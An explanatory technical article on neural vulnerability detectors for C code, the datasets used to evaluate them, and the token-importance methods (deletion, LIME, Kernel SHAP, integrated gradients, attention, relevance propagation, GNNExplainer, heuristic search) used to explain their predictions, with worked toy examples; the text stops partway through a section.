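# Why neural vulnerability detectors weight some code tokens above others, and why the model's internals do not yet explain it

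## What a vulnerability detector reads and what token importance means

A neural vulnerability detector is a neural network that takes source code and outputs the probability that the code contains a security flaw. Older scanning tools use rules that experts write by hand, which is slow and misses many flaws. A detector instead learns from thousands of pieces of code labeled as vulnerable or not. It doesn't give reasons for its output, so a developer who gets a probability of 0.9 for a function cannot see which part of the function raised it. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods that give each token an importance score, a number for how much the token contributed to one prediction. A token is the smallest unit of code the detector reads, such as a keyword, operator, bracket or name.

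A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. A classic one in the C language is a copy into a buffer without a check on length:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The array `buf` has room for sixteen characters. The library function `strcpy` copies from `name` until it reaches the zero byte that ends the string, however far away that is. If `name` holds more than fifteen characters, the copy runs past the end of `buf` and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it in memory. An attacker who controls `name` can crash the program this way, and sometimes take it over. One extra line repairs the function:

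```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

Both versions contain the same call to `strcpy`, but it is dangerous in only one. A detector that has learned only to associate `strcpy` with vulnerabilities will flag both.

### From source code to a probability

A detector's designer must first choose how much code counts as one example. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) classifies whole functions. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) uses a smaller unit, the code gadget, which is a set of statements linked by data or control dependence that need not be next to each other. A statement depends on another for data if it uses a value the other has set, and for control if the other determines whether it runs. VulDeePecker builds its gadgets around calls to library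 functions, because many vulnerabilities involve such calls. In the paper's worked example, the call is again a `strcpy`. The tool traces each of the call's two arguments back through the program and keeps the statements that can affect it, three lines for the destination and six for the source string, some of them in a different function. Merging the two sets and dropping the duplicate leaves a gadget of eight lines.

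VulDeePecker then removes comments and replaces the programmer's own names with numbered placeholders. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) explains that programmers can invent unlimited names, all of which the network would otherwise have to handle. In the example above, `name` becomes `VAR1` and `buf` becomes `VAR2`, so the copy reads `strcpy(VAR2, VAR1);`. That line splits into seven tokens: the function name, two brackets, two placeholders, a comma and a semicolon. Transformer models usually keep the original names and break the rarer ones into pieces, so one variable may reach the network as several tokens. Replacing names limits what an importance score can reveal, because a network that sees only `VAR2` cannot use the word `buf`, as it could if the original name were kept.

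Next, the detector turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. VulDeePecker uses word2vec, a tool that gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar surroundings, while other detectors learn the vectors during training. VulDeePecker's network takes inputs of a fixed size, so the system pads short gadgets with zeros and trims long ones. If a gadget was traced backwards from a call, the system pads or trims it at the front. This keeps the call at the end, which gives the network a positional cue that isn't in the source code.

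The network then combines the vectors, and the main designs do this differently:

- A recurrent network, such as the one in VulDeePecker, reads the tokens in order, forwards and backwards, and carries a running memory along.
- A convolutional network slides small filters over short runs of neighbouring tokens.
- A graph network, such as Devign, turns the code into a graph whose edges record syntax, control flow and data flow, and repeatedly updates the vector at each node from those of its neighbours.
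- A transformer updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, and computes the weights from the tokens themselves.

Chakraborty and colleagues show why it matters how a detector represents code, using a function that advances a pointer in a loop and later frees it. This is a flaw because C allows a program to free a buffer only through a pointer to its start. The two statements that cause it, `data++` and `free(data)`, are far apart in the token sequence, but a single data-flow edge joins them in the graph.

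A general language model can also serve as a detector. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods, fine-tuning, which adds a classification layer and trains all the model's weights on labelled functions, and prompting, which asks the model whether a function is vulnerable. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) instead trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's hidden states (the vectors that represent its tokens at a given layer), without having the model write an answer.

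In detectors trained as classifiers, the last step is much the same whatever the network. Chakraborty and colleagues set it out formally. The network compresses a piece of code *x* into one vector *h*, and a final layer turns *h* into a number between 0 and 1:

ŷ = σ(W·h + b)

Here W and b are learned weights and σ is a function that squeezes the result into that range. Training looks for the parameters θ under which the labels *y* in the training set D are most probable:

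θ* = argmax_θ ∏_(x,y)∈D p(y | x, θ)

The label is the only part of this formula that concerns security. The formula has no term for the line where the flaw sits, so training rewards any pattern of tokens that predicts the label, even if a security reviewer would find it irrelevant.

### What it means for a token to matter

Suppose a detector gives the first version of `greet` a 0.93 probability of being vulnerable, and the probability falls to 0.40 when someone deletes the token `strcpy`. Researchers call this kind of controlled change a perturbation. The size of the drop is one simple importance score, and it shows that the token changes the output.

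The model may weight `strcpy` for several reasons, all of which would produce the same drop in score when the token is deleted. The network may have learned to connect the copy with a missing length check, or `strcpy` may only have appeared more often in vulnerable training examples than in safe ones. The deletion may also have left broken code unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may have lowered the score. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to alter components inside the model and observe the output, and also examine the training data that could have led the model to weight the token.

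Whether a token is related to the flaw depends on the program, so an expert can judge it without looking at the detector. In `greet`, `strcpy` is related because it performs the overflow. Yet the detector may weight it for a poor reason, one that would make it flag the repaired version as well. Detectors also sometimes reach the correct verdict through a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the flaw, such as a naming habit in one project. An importance score can therefore describe the detector accurately but be useless for finding the bug, or identify the right line but reveal little about how the detector reached its verdict.

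In 2021, Zou and colleagues published a search method for finding the most influential tokens in a code gadget. They listed among its limitations that they could not explain why a detector ranks one token above another, and they thought an explanation would require examining the model's internals. They also noted that the tokens their method picked had no obvious security meaning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a token that means nothing to a reviewer on its own may still carry information for the network in combination with others. Finally, they acknowledged that their search, a heuristic that does not try every combination, may have missed the most important factors, so even the list of influential tokens is provisional.

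### The datasets and the paired test

Much of the evidence about these detectors comes from four collections of C and C++ code. The oldest, the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), is maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and holds test programs with known flaws, many written for the purpose. Li and colleagues took 9,851 of VulDeePecker's programs from SARD and only 840 from the National Vulnerability Database, which covers production software. SARD's programs are clean and plentiful, but simple. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran the trained VulDeePecker on real code, its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from the published 86.9% to 11.12%. Retraining on real code raised it only to 17.68%.

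The Devign dataset consists of real functions. Its public part comes from two projects, the multimedia library FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU, and about 45% of its functions are labeled vulnerable, a far higher share than in ordinary software. Big-Vul, presented in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020), covers more projects, with 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types from 348 GitHub projects. Fan and colleagues gathered them by following links from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to the code changes behind each entry.

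Both datasets label the old version of a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But developers who fix a flaw often change the surrounding code too. Ding and colleagues manually checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in Devign and found that only 24% were. For Big-Vul, they cite an earlier check that found 25%. They also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test set were exact copies of training examples, so a detector could score well there by memorizing training examples.

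To build a better dataset, PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues pooled Big-Vul with three similar collections, left out Devign, and removed duplicates. They labeled a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the National Vulnerability Database's description pointed to it. Manual checks found that 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, and its test set contains only code newer than the code in its training set. StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms) of 68.26% when trained and tested on Big-Vul. The model trained on Big-Vul scored 3.09% when tested on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul instead raised the score to 18.05%.

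PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, which share at least 80% of their text. The two versions of `greet` are a small example. A detector can label both functions correctly, call both vulnerable, call both benign, or get both labels wrong. The test is hard because the two functions share nearly everything a detector might use. The project's naming style, the length of the function and the presence of `strcpy` shift both scores in about the same direction, so only the few tokens that the repair changed can separate the two. The pairs are especially useful for judging token weights because a detector that relies on spurious features will tend to give both functions the same label.

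Ding and colleagues found that StarCoder2, after fine-tuning on PrimeVul, labeled both members correctly in 2.30% of the test pairs and called both benign in 88.30%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.94% of pairs right, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. Guessing scores higher partly because it splits half the pairs, giving their members different labels, while a detector that calls almost everything benign rarely does. StarCoder2 split about 20 of the 564 test pairs, labeling 13 correctly and 7 in reverse. GPT-4 split about a fifth and was right on three in five of those. There may be a faint signal in these results, but it is far from a working detector.

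Repairs often add a check, so a detector might succeed on pairs by learning that an extra `if` marks the patched version, without relating it to the danger. Ding and colleagues raise a different problem, that judging one function alone "may be asking an impossible question", because another part of the program may already have made the input safe. If every caller of `greet` passes a short name, the missing check does no harm.

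The number of pairs varies between papers. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) gives the original 5,480, while *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) counts 3,789 in the public release. Lbath and Amini report the same 3,789 for their training pairs alone. Pair results from different papers may therefore come from different subsets.

Lbath and Amini describe language-model agents that find real vulnerabilities much as a security expert would, by running analysis tools, reading the surrounding code and testing hypotheses. As of 2026, systems that judge one function at a time were still weak on PrimeVul's pairs. VulTriage, which Lbath and Amini regard as the best published system of that type, adds background knowledge and facts about the program to the prompt. In its best run in their tests, it classified 59.2% of functions correctly, where chance is 50%, and got both functions right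 in 26.0% of pairs. REVA's probe was about as accurate. The published accuracy for a run of VulTriage on GPT-4o is 63.6%, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce it. Agents take minutes to reach a verdict, which is too slow to check every function as coding tools write it, so the faster single-function detectors are still useful as a first screen. Importance scores also suit these detectors better, because an agent's verdict rests partly on tool output and other files it opened, and scores for the tokens of one function would cover only part of that evidence.

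## How a token gets an importance score

An importance score compares a detector's output on a piece of code with its output when some tokens are missing or have less influence. To make this comparison, researchers can delete a token, delete random groups of tokens, start from a blank input and fade the code in, or follow the output back through the network's layers. The scores depend on which method they choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions, so a ranking of tokens means little to a reader who doesn't know how the method treats a missing token.

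In the formulas below, f(x) is the detector's output on code x, n is the number of tokens and φᵢ is the score of token i. Many methods aim for a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output they explain:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x′ is a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of blank tokens. The output f can be the probability or the logit, which the final layer converts to a probability by applying σ. The same change in probability corresponds to a larger change in the logit when the probability is near 0 or 1. For example, a rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the logit, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only 0.41.

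A toy detector for the `greet` function, adapted from a two-feature example that Sarpong and Commey use, helps to compare the methods. It gives a probability of 0.9 if the code contains both `strcpy` and `16`, and 0.1 otherwise. If a and b equal 1 when the two tokens are present and 0 when they are absent, its formula is:

f = 0.1 + 0.8·a·b

Every other token is irrelevant to it. The two that matter raise the output by 0.8 together, and neither has any effect alone.

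### Deleting one token at a time

The simplest score is the drop in output from the earlier example of deleting `strcpy`:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

The method works on any detector and needs one run on the original code plus one for each token. A positive score means the token raised the detector's output. The main assumption is that changing one token while keeping the rest fixed reveals that token's effect.

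Removing either relevant token lowers the toy detector's output to 0.1, so each gets a score of 0.8. The scores sum to 1.6, twice the change from removing both tokens, so completeness fails. Scores can also be too low when tokens are redundant. Suppose a function contains two unchecked copies, and either one is enough for the detector to output 0.9. Deleting only one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of zero even though the verdict depends entirely on them.

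Researchers can replace the token with a neutral one instead of deleting it. Deletion shifts the positions of other tokens, which matters in a detector such as VulDeePecker, where padding puts the library call in a predictable place. Replacement keeps the positions, but the substitute may not be neutral, because the network may have learned something about that token too.

### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

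Another approach is to delete many different groups of tokens and fit a simple model to the results. This simple model is a local surrogate, an approximation of the detector that only has to hold for code close to the original. A mask z records which tokens each altered copy keeps, with zᵢ = 1 for a token that stays and 0 for one that goes. The surrogate is a weighted sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

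The method chooses the φ values that make g(z) match the detector's outputs as closely as possible:

minimize Σ w(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the detector's output on the altered copy and w(z) is the weight of that copy in the fit. The coefficients then serve as importance scores. LIME, the best-known method of this type, treats the detector as a black box and, as *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes it, learns a sparse linear model, so most tokens get a coefficient of zero. LIME's main assumption is that the detector behaves almost linearly near the original code.

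The toy detector breaks this assumption. It outputs 0.9 when both relevant tokens are present and 0.1 for the other three combinations. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear fit has φ₀ = −0.1 and a coefficient of 0.4 for each token. This surrogate predicts 0.7 for the full code instead of 0.9, and −0.1 for the copy without either token, which is impossible for a probability. Its error is 0.2 on every copy. Users can't see this error from the coefficients alone, so a report of surrogate scores should also include a measure of how well the surrogate fits.

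Kernel SHAP uses the same weighted sum but chooses the weights so that the coefficients become Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For tokens, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the detector's output when only the tokens in S are present. If the tokens are added one at a time, a token's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

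In the toy example, `strcpy` is added before `16` in half of the orders, where it changes nothing, and after `16` in the other half, where it raises the output by 0.8. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.4. The value for `16` is also 0.4, so the two add up to the correct total. The method also handles the function with two interchangeable copies, where whichever copy is added first gets credit for 0.8 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.4 instead of zero.

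Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions at once. The scores add up to the total, tokens with identical effects get identical scores, a token that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. But the exact calculation requires 2ⁿ sets of tokens. Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible above 20 features, where there are already more than a million sets, and a short code gadget can easily have 50 tokens. Kernel SHAP therefore takes a sample of masks and weights them by:

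w(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |z|) · |z| · (n − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of tokens the mask keeps, and C(n, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. For 50 tokens, a mask that drops one token has a weight of 0.02, while a mask that keeps half has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. There are far more masks that keep half, but their total weight is still less than a tenth of the total for masks that drop one token. So most of the evidence comes from code that is either nearly complete or nearly empty.

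The formula does not specify what should replace the absent tokens in the detector's input. By default, Kernel SHAP replaces them with reference values chosen without regard to the tokens that remain. This is harmless if features are independent, but tokens in code depend closely on each other. An opening bracket requires a closing one, and a variable requires a declaration. Another option is to average the detector's output over real code that shares the tokens in S, but this average is hard to estimate, and it gives different Shapley values whenever tokens are correlated.

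LEMNA is a surrogate method for security classifiers, including recurrent networks that read code in sequence. It makes two changes to the linear model. Instead of fitting one line, it fits a mixture of K linear models, so it can follow a detector whose output bends near the original code:

f(x) ≈ Σₖ λₖ·(βₖ·x + εₖ)

The λₖ are the weights of the different models, the βₖ their coefficients and the εₖ their errors. LEMNA also limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ within each model:

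|βₖ₂ − βₖ₁| + |βₖ₃ − βₖ₂| + … + |βₖₙ − βₖ,ₙ₋₁| ≤ B

With this second change, the fused lasso, LEMNA tends to score adjacent tokens as a group, and a smaller bound B forces larger groups. To fit the mixture, LEMNA alternates between assigning the altered copies to the K models and recalculating the coefficients. It then selects the model that best approximates the detector around the original code and ranks the tokens by that model's coefficients.

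The fused lasso suits code in which the relevant tokens are adjacent, such as `strcpy`, its bracket and its first argument. It helps less with dependencies between distant tokens. In the previous section's example, a loop advances a pointer that the program later frees. Those two statements can be many tokens apart, and LEMNA has no term that links them. The constraint can also raise the score of a comma or bracket just because it is next to an influential token.

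### Following the gradient from a neutral input

Deletion and surrogate methods need only the detector's outputs. Researchers with access to the network's weights can also use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an input value changes. The plain gradient is a poor score because the network's final layer applies the sigmoid function σ. Its slope at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. A token that helped make the detector almost certain can therefore have a gradient near zero.

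Integrated gradients avoids this problem by collecting the gradient along a path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, the actual code at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The method adds up the network's sensitivity to token i along this path and multiplies the total by the distance the token has moved from the baseline. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) if the integral is approximated well enough.

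The words `strcpy` and "blank" can't be blended, so integrated gradients works on the vectors that represent tokens and adds up the results over all the numbers in each vector. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to transformer detectors and gives a sequence of padding tokens as an example of a baseline. It replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a limited number of points. The paper's printed token formula omits the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), although its general formula includes it. Without this factor, the scores measure average sensitivity and no longer add up to the change in output.

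The central assumption is that the baseline is neutral. With a baseline that lacks both tokens, the toy detector's sensitivity to `strcpy` is 0.8α at point α, because the other token is only partly present. Integrating gives 0.4 for each token. If the baseline omits `strcpy` but already contains `16`, only `strcpy` changes along the path, so it gets the full 0.8 and `16` gets zero. Both results are correct, but the first divides the score difference between blank code and the full function, while the second covers only the effect of adding `strcpy` to code that already contains `16`.

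The detector's output on the baseline is therefore worth checking. If a network gives a row of padding a probability of 0.6 and a function 0.9, integrated gradients explains the difference of 0.3 but not the first 0.6. Most points on the path between the two inputs also don't correspond to real code. For example, a vector halfway between padding and `strcpy` isn't any token's vector. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, but its gradients there still count towards the score.

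### Adding up attention weights

Transformer detectors calculate weights of their own that look like ready-made importance scores. For each token, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens and turns the results into weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K contain the queries and keys, and d is the length of a key vector. Softmax makes all weights positive and each row sum to one. Aᵢⱼ is the weight given to token j's value vector in computing token i's new vector. Each attention head performs one such calculation. CodeBERT, which researchers often adapt for vulnerability detection, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

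The rule that each row sums to one determines which sums can rank tokens. The following invented weights for three tokens in one head show why:

| Token giving the weight | to `strcpy` | to `(` | to `buf` | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| `(` | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| `buf` | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total received | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Every token gives out a total of 1.0, so the right-hand column cannot distinguish them. A usable score has to count the weights a token receives:

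φⱼ = Σₕ Σᵢ Aₕ,ᵢⱼ

with h running over the heads of a layer and i over the tokens that give the weight. In this example, `strcpy` comes first with 1.8.

The attention formula printed in Pintore and colleagues' paper adds up a token's outgoing attention weights. Their description suggests that they mean the weights a token receives, so the formula probably sums over the wrong index by mistake. Outgoing weights sum to 1 in each head, so with 12 heads every token would score exactly 12, and a line of ten tokens would score 120 whatever it contained. Using the formula as printed would therefore rank lines by length.

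Researchers also differ in which layers they count. *Learning to Explain* describes raw attention as the average of the weights in the last layer. But by then the vector at each position contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on the position of `buf` may reflect information from `strcpy`. Attention rollout is meant to account for this by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers, which traces how weight could have passed from the input to the last layer. Other methods, including AttCAT, combine attention weights with gradients, so to score highly a token needs some effect on the output as well as a high weight.

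Using attention weights as importance scores assumes that a token with more weight has more influence on the prediction. The weight determines how much of a token's value vector the network adds, but that vector may be small, or later layers may not use it. The attention formula also doesn't include the vulnerability probability, so retraining only the final layer for a different task would leave the weights unchanged.

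### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the detector's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, until it reaches the tokens. The total stays the same at each step:

Σ R(input) = … = Σ R(layer l) = Σ R(layer l + 1) = … = f(x)

R is the relevance of a neuron. A basic rule for an ordinary layer divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed:

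Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of the lower neuron and wᵢⱼ is its connection to the upper neuron j. If an upper neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons below contribute 3 and 1 to it, their shares of the relevance are 0.6 and 0.2. If they contribute 3 and −2.9 instead, the sum in the denominator is only 0.1, and their shares become 24 and −23.2. The total is still 0.8, but neither share is useful. Practical versions of the rule add a small amount to the denominator to prevent such extremes.

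Attention layers need further rules because they multiply weights by values, and both depend on the input. Pintore and colleagues use AttnLRP, a version of LRP that adds these rules. It assigns a relevance to every neuron in the transformer, including each entry of a token's vector. The token's score is the sum of the relevances of those entries.

The conservation rule guarantees that the scores add up, but it doesn't determine how to divide the relevance at each step. The method's designer chooses the local rules that do this, so the main assumption lies in those rules. Two networks that produce identical outputs for every input can get different relevance scores if their layers differ, whereas integrated gradients always gives such networks the same scores. Sensitivity to the network's structure could help research into a model's internals, but only if the rules follow the actual computation.

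Pintore and colleagues calculate attention, AttnLRP and integrated-gradients scores for each token and then add them up by line:

r(line) = Σ r(token in that line)

The results are rescaled to a range from 0 to 1 so that the methods can be compared. Adding up the token scores in a line favours long lines if all the scores are positive, as they are with attention. If scores can also be negative, influential tokens can cancel each other out. For example, a line with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 has the same total as a line whose tokens all score 0.

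### Finding the part of a graph that supports the verdict

Some detectors represent code as a graph, with edges as well as nodes, so an explanation should also show which connections between statements matter. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) introduced IVDetect, which does this with GNNExplainer, a tool that looks for a small subgraph that leads the detector to nearly the same prediction as the whole graph.

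Formally, GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph Gₛ that shares the most information with the detector's verdict Y:

maximize MI(Y, Gₛ) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = Gₛ)

MI stands for mutual information and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant for a trained detector, so the task is to minimize the second term, the uncertainty that remains when the detector receives only the subgraph. If the detector assigns a 0.95 probability of vulnerability from the subgraph alone, the uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit at a probability of 0.5. A subgraph that led the detector to assign a high probability to the opposite label would also give low entropy, so the target has to be the original prediction.

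GNNExplainer limits the number of edges in an explanation, because otherwise the whole graph would be a perfect answer. Trying every subgraph is impractical, since a graph with 30 edges has over a billion sets of edges. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge an adjustable value and trains these values, together called the edge mask, for the one prediction it is explaining while keeping the detector's weights fixed. The edges with the highest values form the explanation. This method assumes that a small subgraph carries most of the evidence and that the detector behaves sensibly on an incomplete graph.

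IVDetect scores statements and the dependencies between them. Each node in its graph is a whole statement, and the network compresses several kinds of information about that statement into one vector before the graph stage begins. An edge mask therefore can't show whether `copy_to_user` or the variable beside it made a statement influential. One kind of information is a sequence of name fragments, so `copy_to_user` becomes "copy", "to" and "user". This sequence contains only the names of variables, methods and classes, and omits single-character fragments. Operators and brackets can still affect the vector through a second component, which encodes the statement's syntax tree.

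Li, Wang and Nguyen illustrate the result with a Linux kernel vulnerability, CVE-2016-6156. A driver reads a message header from a user's program and reserves memory based on the sizes in it. It then reads the whole message, including the header a second time. Another thread can change the sizes between the two reads, so the driver may work with a length that doesn't match the memory it reserved. The fix compares the sizes from the two reads and changes the length used in a later copy back to the user. The paper lists statements from IVDetect's subgraph, including the second read, the call that passes the command to the device and the faulty copy. The first read is not on the list, although the flaw requires both reads.

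For the paper's evaluation, the researchers trained the detector on the Devign dataset and one published by Chakraborty and colleagues, then applied it to Big-Vul. Explanations that listed five statements were correct in 67% of cases, which was 12.3% to 400% better than an attention-based alternative and 9% to 400% better than a gradient-based one.

The criterion for a correct explanation was generous, since one statement from the repair was enough. Where the repair only added code, the subgraph needed only one statement with a data or control dependence on the addition. The test also covered only vulnerable functions that the detector had already classified correctly. Unusually, Li, Wang and Nguyen divided these functions into training, tuning and test sets and used the repaired statements as labels to train the interpretation part. GNNExplainer needs no such labels, because it fits a new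 mask to each prediction. If the labels helped shape the explanations, some of the 67% may come from learning where repairs usually occur, and would be weak evidence of what the detector relied on.

*Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) calls explainers of this type factual, because they identify features of the existing code that contribute to the prediction. It favours counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the code that would reverse the prediction. The two can give different answers, for example when a function contains two unchecked copy operations. A subgraph with one of them may be enough to preserve a vulnerable verdict, but removing that one won't reverse the verdict because the other remains.

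### Searching for combinations of tokens

*Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (Zou et al., 2021) presents a search method that also looks for changes that reverse the verdict, but it works on tokens. Zou and colleagues applied it to the code gadgets of VulDeePecker and a related detector, SySeVR. The method deletes combinations of tokens, because the tokens' effects may depend on each other, and then divides each combination's effect among its tokens.

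It begins with the association between tokens. Let Δ(S) be the change in the vulnerable probability after the deletion of all tokens in a set S. If two tokens a and b act independently, the effect of deleting both equals the sum of the separate effects. The general way to measure a departure from this is:

association(a, b) = Δ({a, b}) − Δ({a}) − Δ({b})

In the toy detector, deleting either token changes the output by −0.8, and so does deleting both, so the association is −0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.8. With two interchangeable copies, deleting either one alone changes nothing and deleting both changes the output by −0.8, so the association is −0.8. When the association is far from zero, whether positive or negative, the results of separate deletions are misleading and the tokens need to be tested together.

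The main obstacle is the number of possible combinations. Fifty tokens form about 2.4 million combinations of five or fewer. The method uses a beam search, which keeps only the most promising combinations of each size and extends those by one token. With a beam of ten, the search would need fewer than 2,000 runs of the detector to reach combinations of five tokens. However, if two tokens have no effect separately but a large effect together, the search may discard both before it tries the pair, unless their association leads it to combine them early.

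After the search finds a combination of tokens whose deletion flips the predicted label, it leaves those tokens out and looks for further deletions that push the output back towards the original label. It keeps alternating between these two directions, so it finds tokens that support the prediction as well as tokens that work against it.

Suppose a detector gives the repaired version of `greet` a 0.02 probability of being vulnerable. Deleting the token `return` raises the probability to 0.80 and flips the label from safe to vulnerable. Because only one token was deleted, the method attributes the whole change of 0.78 to `return`. Deleting `strcpy` and `16` as well lowers the probability to 0.30, which flips the label back to safe. The method has to divide this change of −0.50 between the two tokens. If it divides the change equally, each token gets a score of −0.25.

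Deleting `strcpy` alone could not have given it this score. The original probability was 0.02, so no deletion could lower it by more than 0.02, however strongly the token pointed to a vulnerability. Removing `return` first raised the probability, which left room for a larger drop when `strcpy` was deleted. The score therefore depends on the order of the search. It measures the effect of `strcpy` in code that no longer contains `return`, while a Shapley value would average its effect over many sets of remaining tokens.

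The detector called the repaired code safe, so `return` counted toward that verdict and `strcpy` counted against it. Δ measures the effect of deleting a token, so a negative score here means the token made the code look more vulnerable.

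## Why the highest-scoring tokens may not be the causes of a prediction

A cause of a detector's prediction is a token, a combination of tokens or a component inside the network that, when changed, alters the output through the computation the model actually performs. A token ranking can give high scores to tokens that are not causes in this sense and a score of zero to real causes.

### Tokens that depend on each other

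The toy detector from the previous section raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 only if the code contains both `strcpy` and `16`. A second toy detector needs just one of them:

f = 0.1 + 0.8·(a + b − a·b)

The two detectors give the same output for the full code and for code without either token. They differ only when one of the two is missing:

| | Both tokens needed | Either token enough |
|---|---|---|
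| Output with both tokens | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with one token | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Output with neither token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Single-deletion scores | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Association | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Deleting one token at a time distinguishes the two rules, but under the second it gives zero to the only tokens that matter. Shapley values identify the right tokens under both rules but don't distinguish the rules. Integrated gradients from a blank baseline and a linear surrogate that weights all four combinations equally have the same problem, because both methods give each token 0.4 under either rule. The surrogate's constant term differs (−0.1 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second), but a ranking of tokens leaves it out.

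Dividing the credit differently wouldn't distinguish the two detectors. The change from blank code to full code is 0.8 for both, so the scores from a complete method must add up to 0.8. If the method also gives equal scores to tokens with identical effects, each of the two tokens gets 0.4 in both detectors.

A developer would want to know which rule applies. Under the first rule, changing either token reverses the verdict, while under the second both have to change. The counterfactual explanations that *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* favours would show which one applies, because they identify the smallest change that reverses the verdict.

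The best remedy is to report interactions next to the scores. The association formula used in Zou and colleagues' 2021 search measures interactions between pairs of tokens. Its value is positive when the tokens work together and negative when one can substitute for the other. For a two-token detector, the association, the two single-deletion scores and the output on the full code are enough to reconstruct all four outputs.

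The formula fails when three tokens are interchangeable. Suppose that any one of three tokens is enough for a probability of 0.9. Deleting one or two of them changes nothing, so every pair has an association of zero, just as it would if the tokens were irrelevant. The probability falls only when all three are deleted. A gadget of 50 tokens contains 19,600 sets of three. A search with a beam of ten tests at most 480 of them, about 2.4%, and its earlier results would not help it find the right set. Testing every set of three is still feasible, but a fourth interchangeable token would raise the number of sets to 230,300. Shapley values work better here because they give each of the three tokens about 0.27. A token with a clearly nonzero Shapley value and a deletion score of zero is therefore a good sign of redundancy that a limited search has missed.

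### Evidence that is missing from the code

The flaw in `greet` is the lack of a length check, and no method can give a score to a token that isn't there. Imagine a detector that reasons as a security reviewer would and raises the probability for `strcpy` only if the check is absent:

f = 0.1 + 0.8·s·(1 − c)

Here s is 1 if the code contains `strcpy`, and c is 1 if it contains the check. A cruder detector ignores the check altogether:

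f = 0.1 + 0.8·s

The good detector and the crude one both correctly flag the vulnerable version of `greet`, with an output of 0.9. Single deletion, Shapley values and integrated gradients from a blank baseline all give the same explanation for both detectors, with a score of 0.8 for `strcpy` and zero for everything else.

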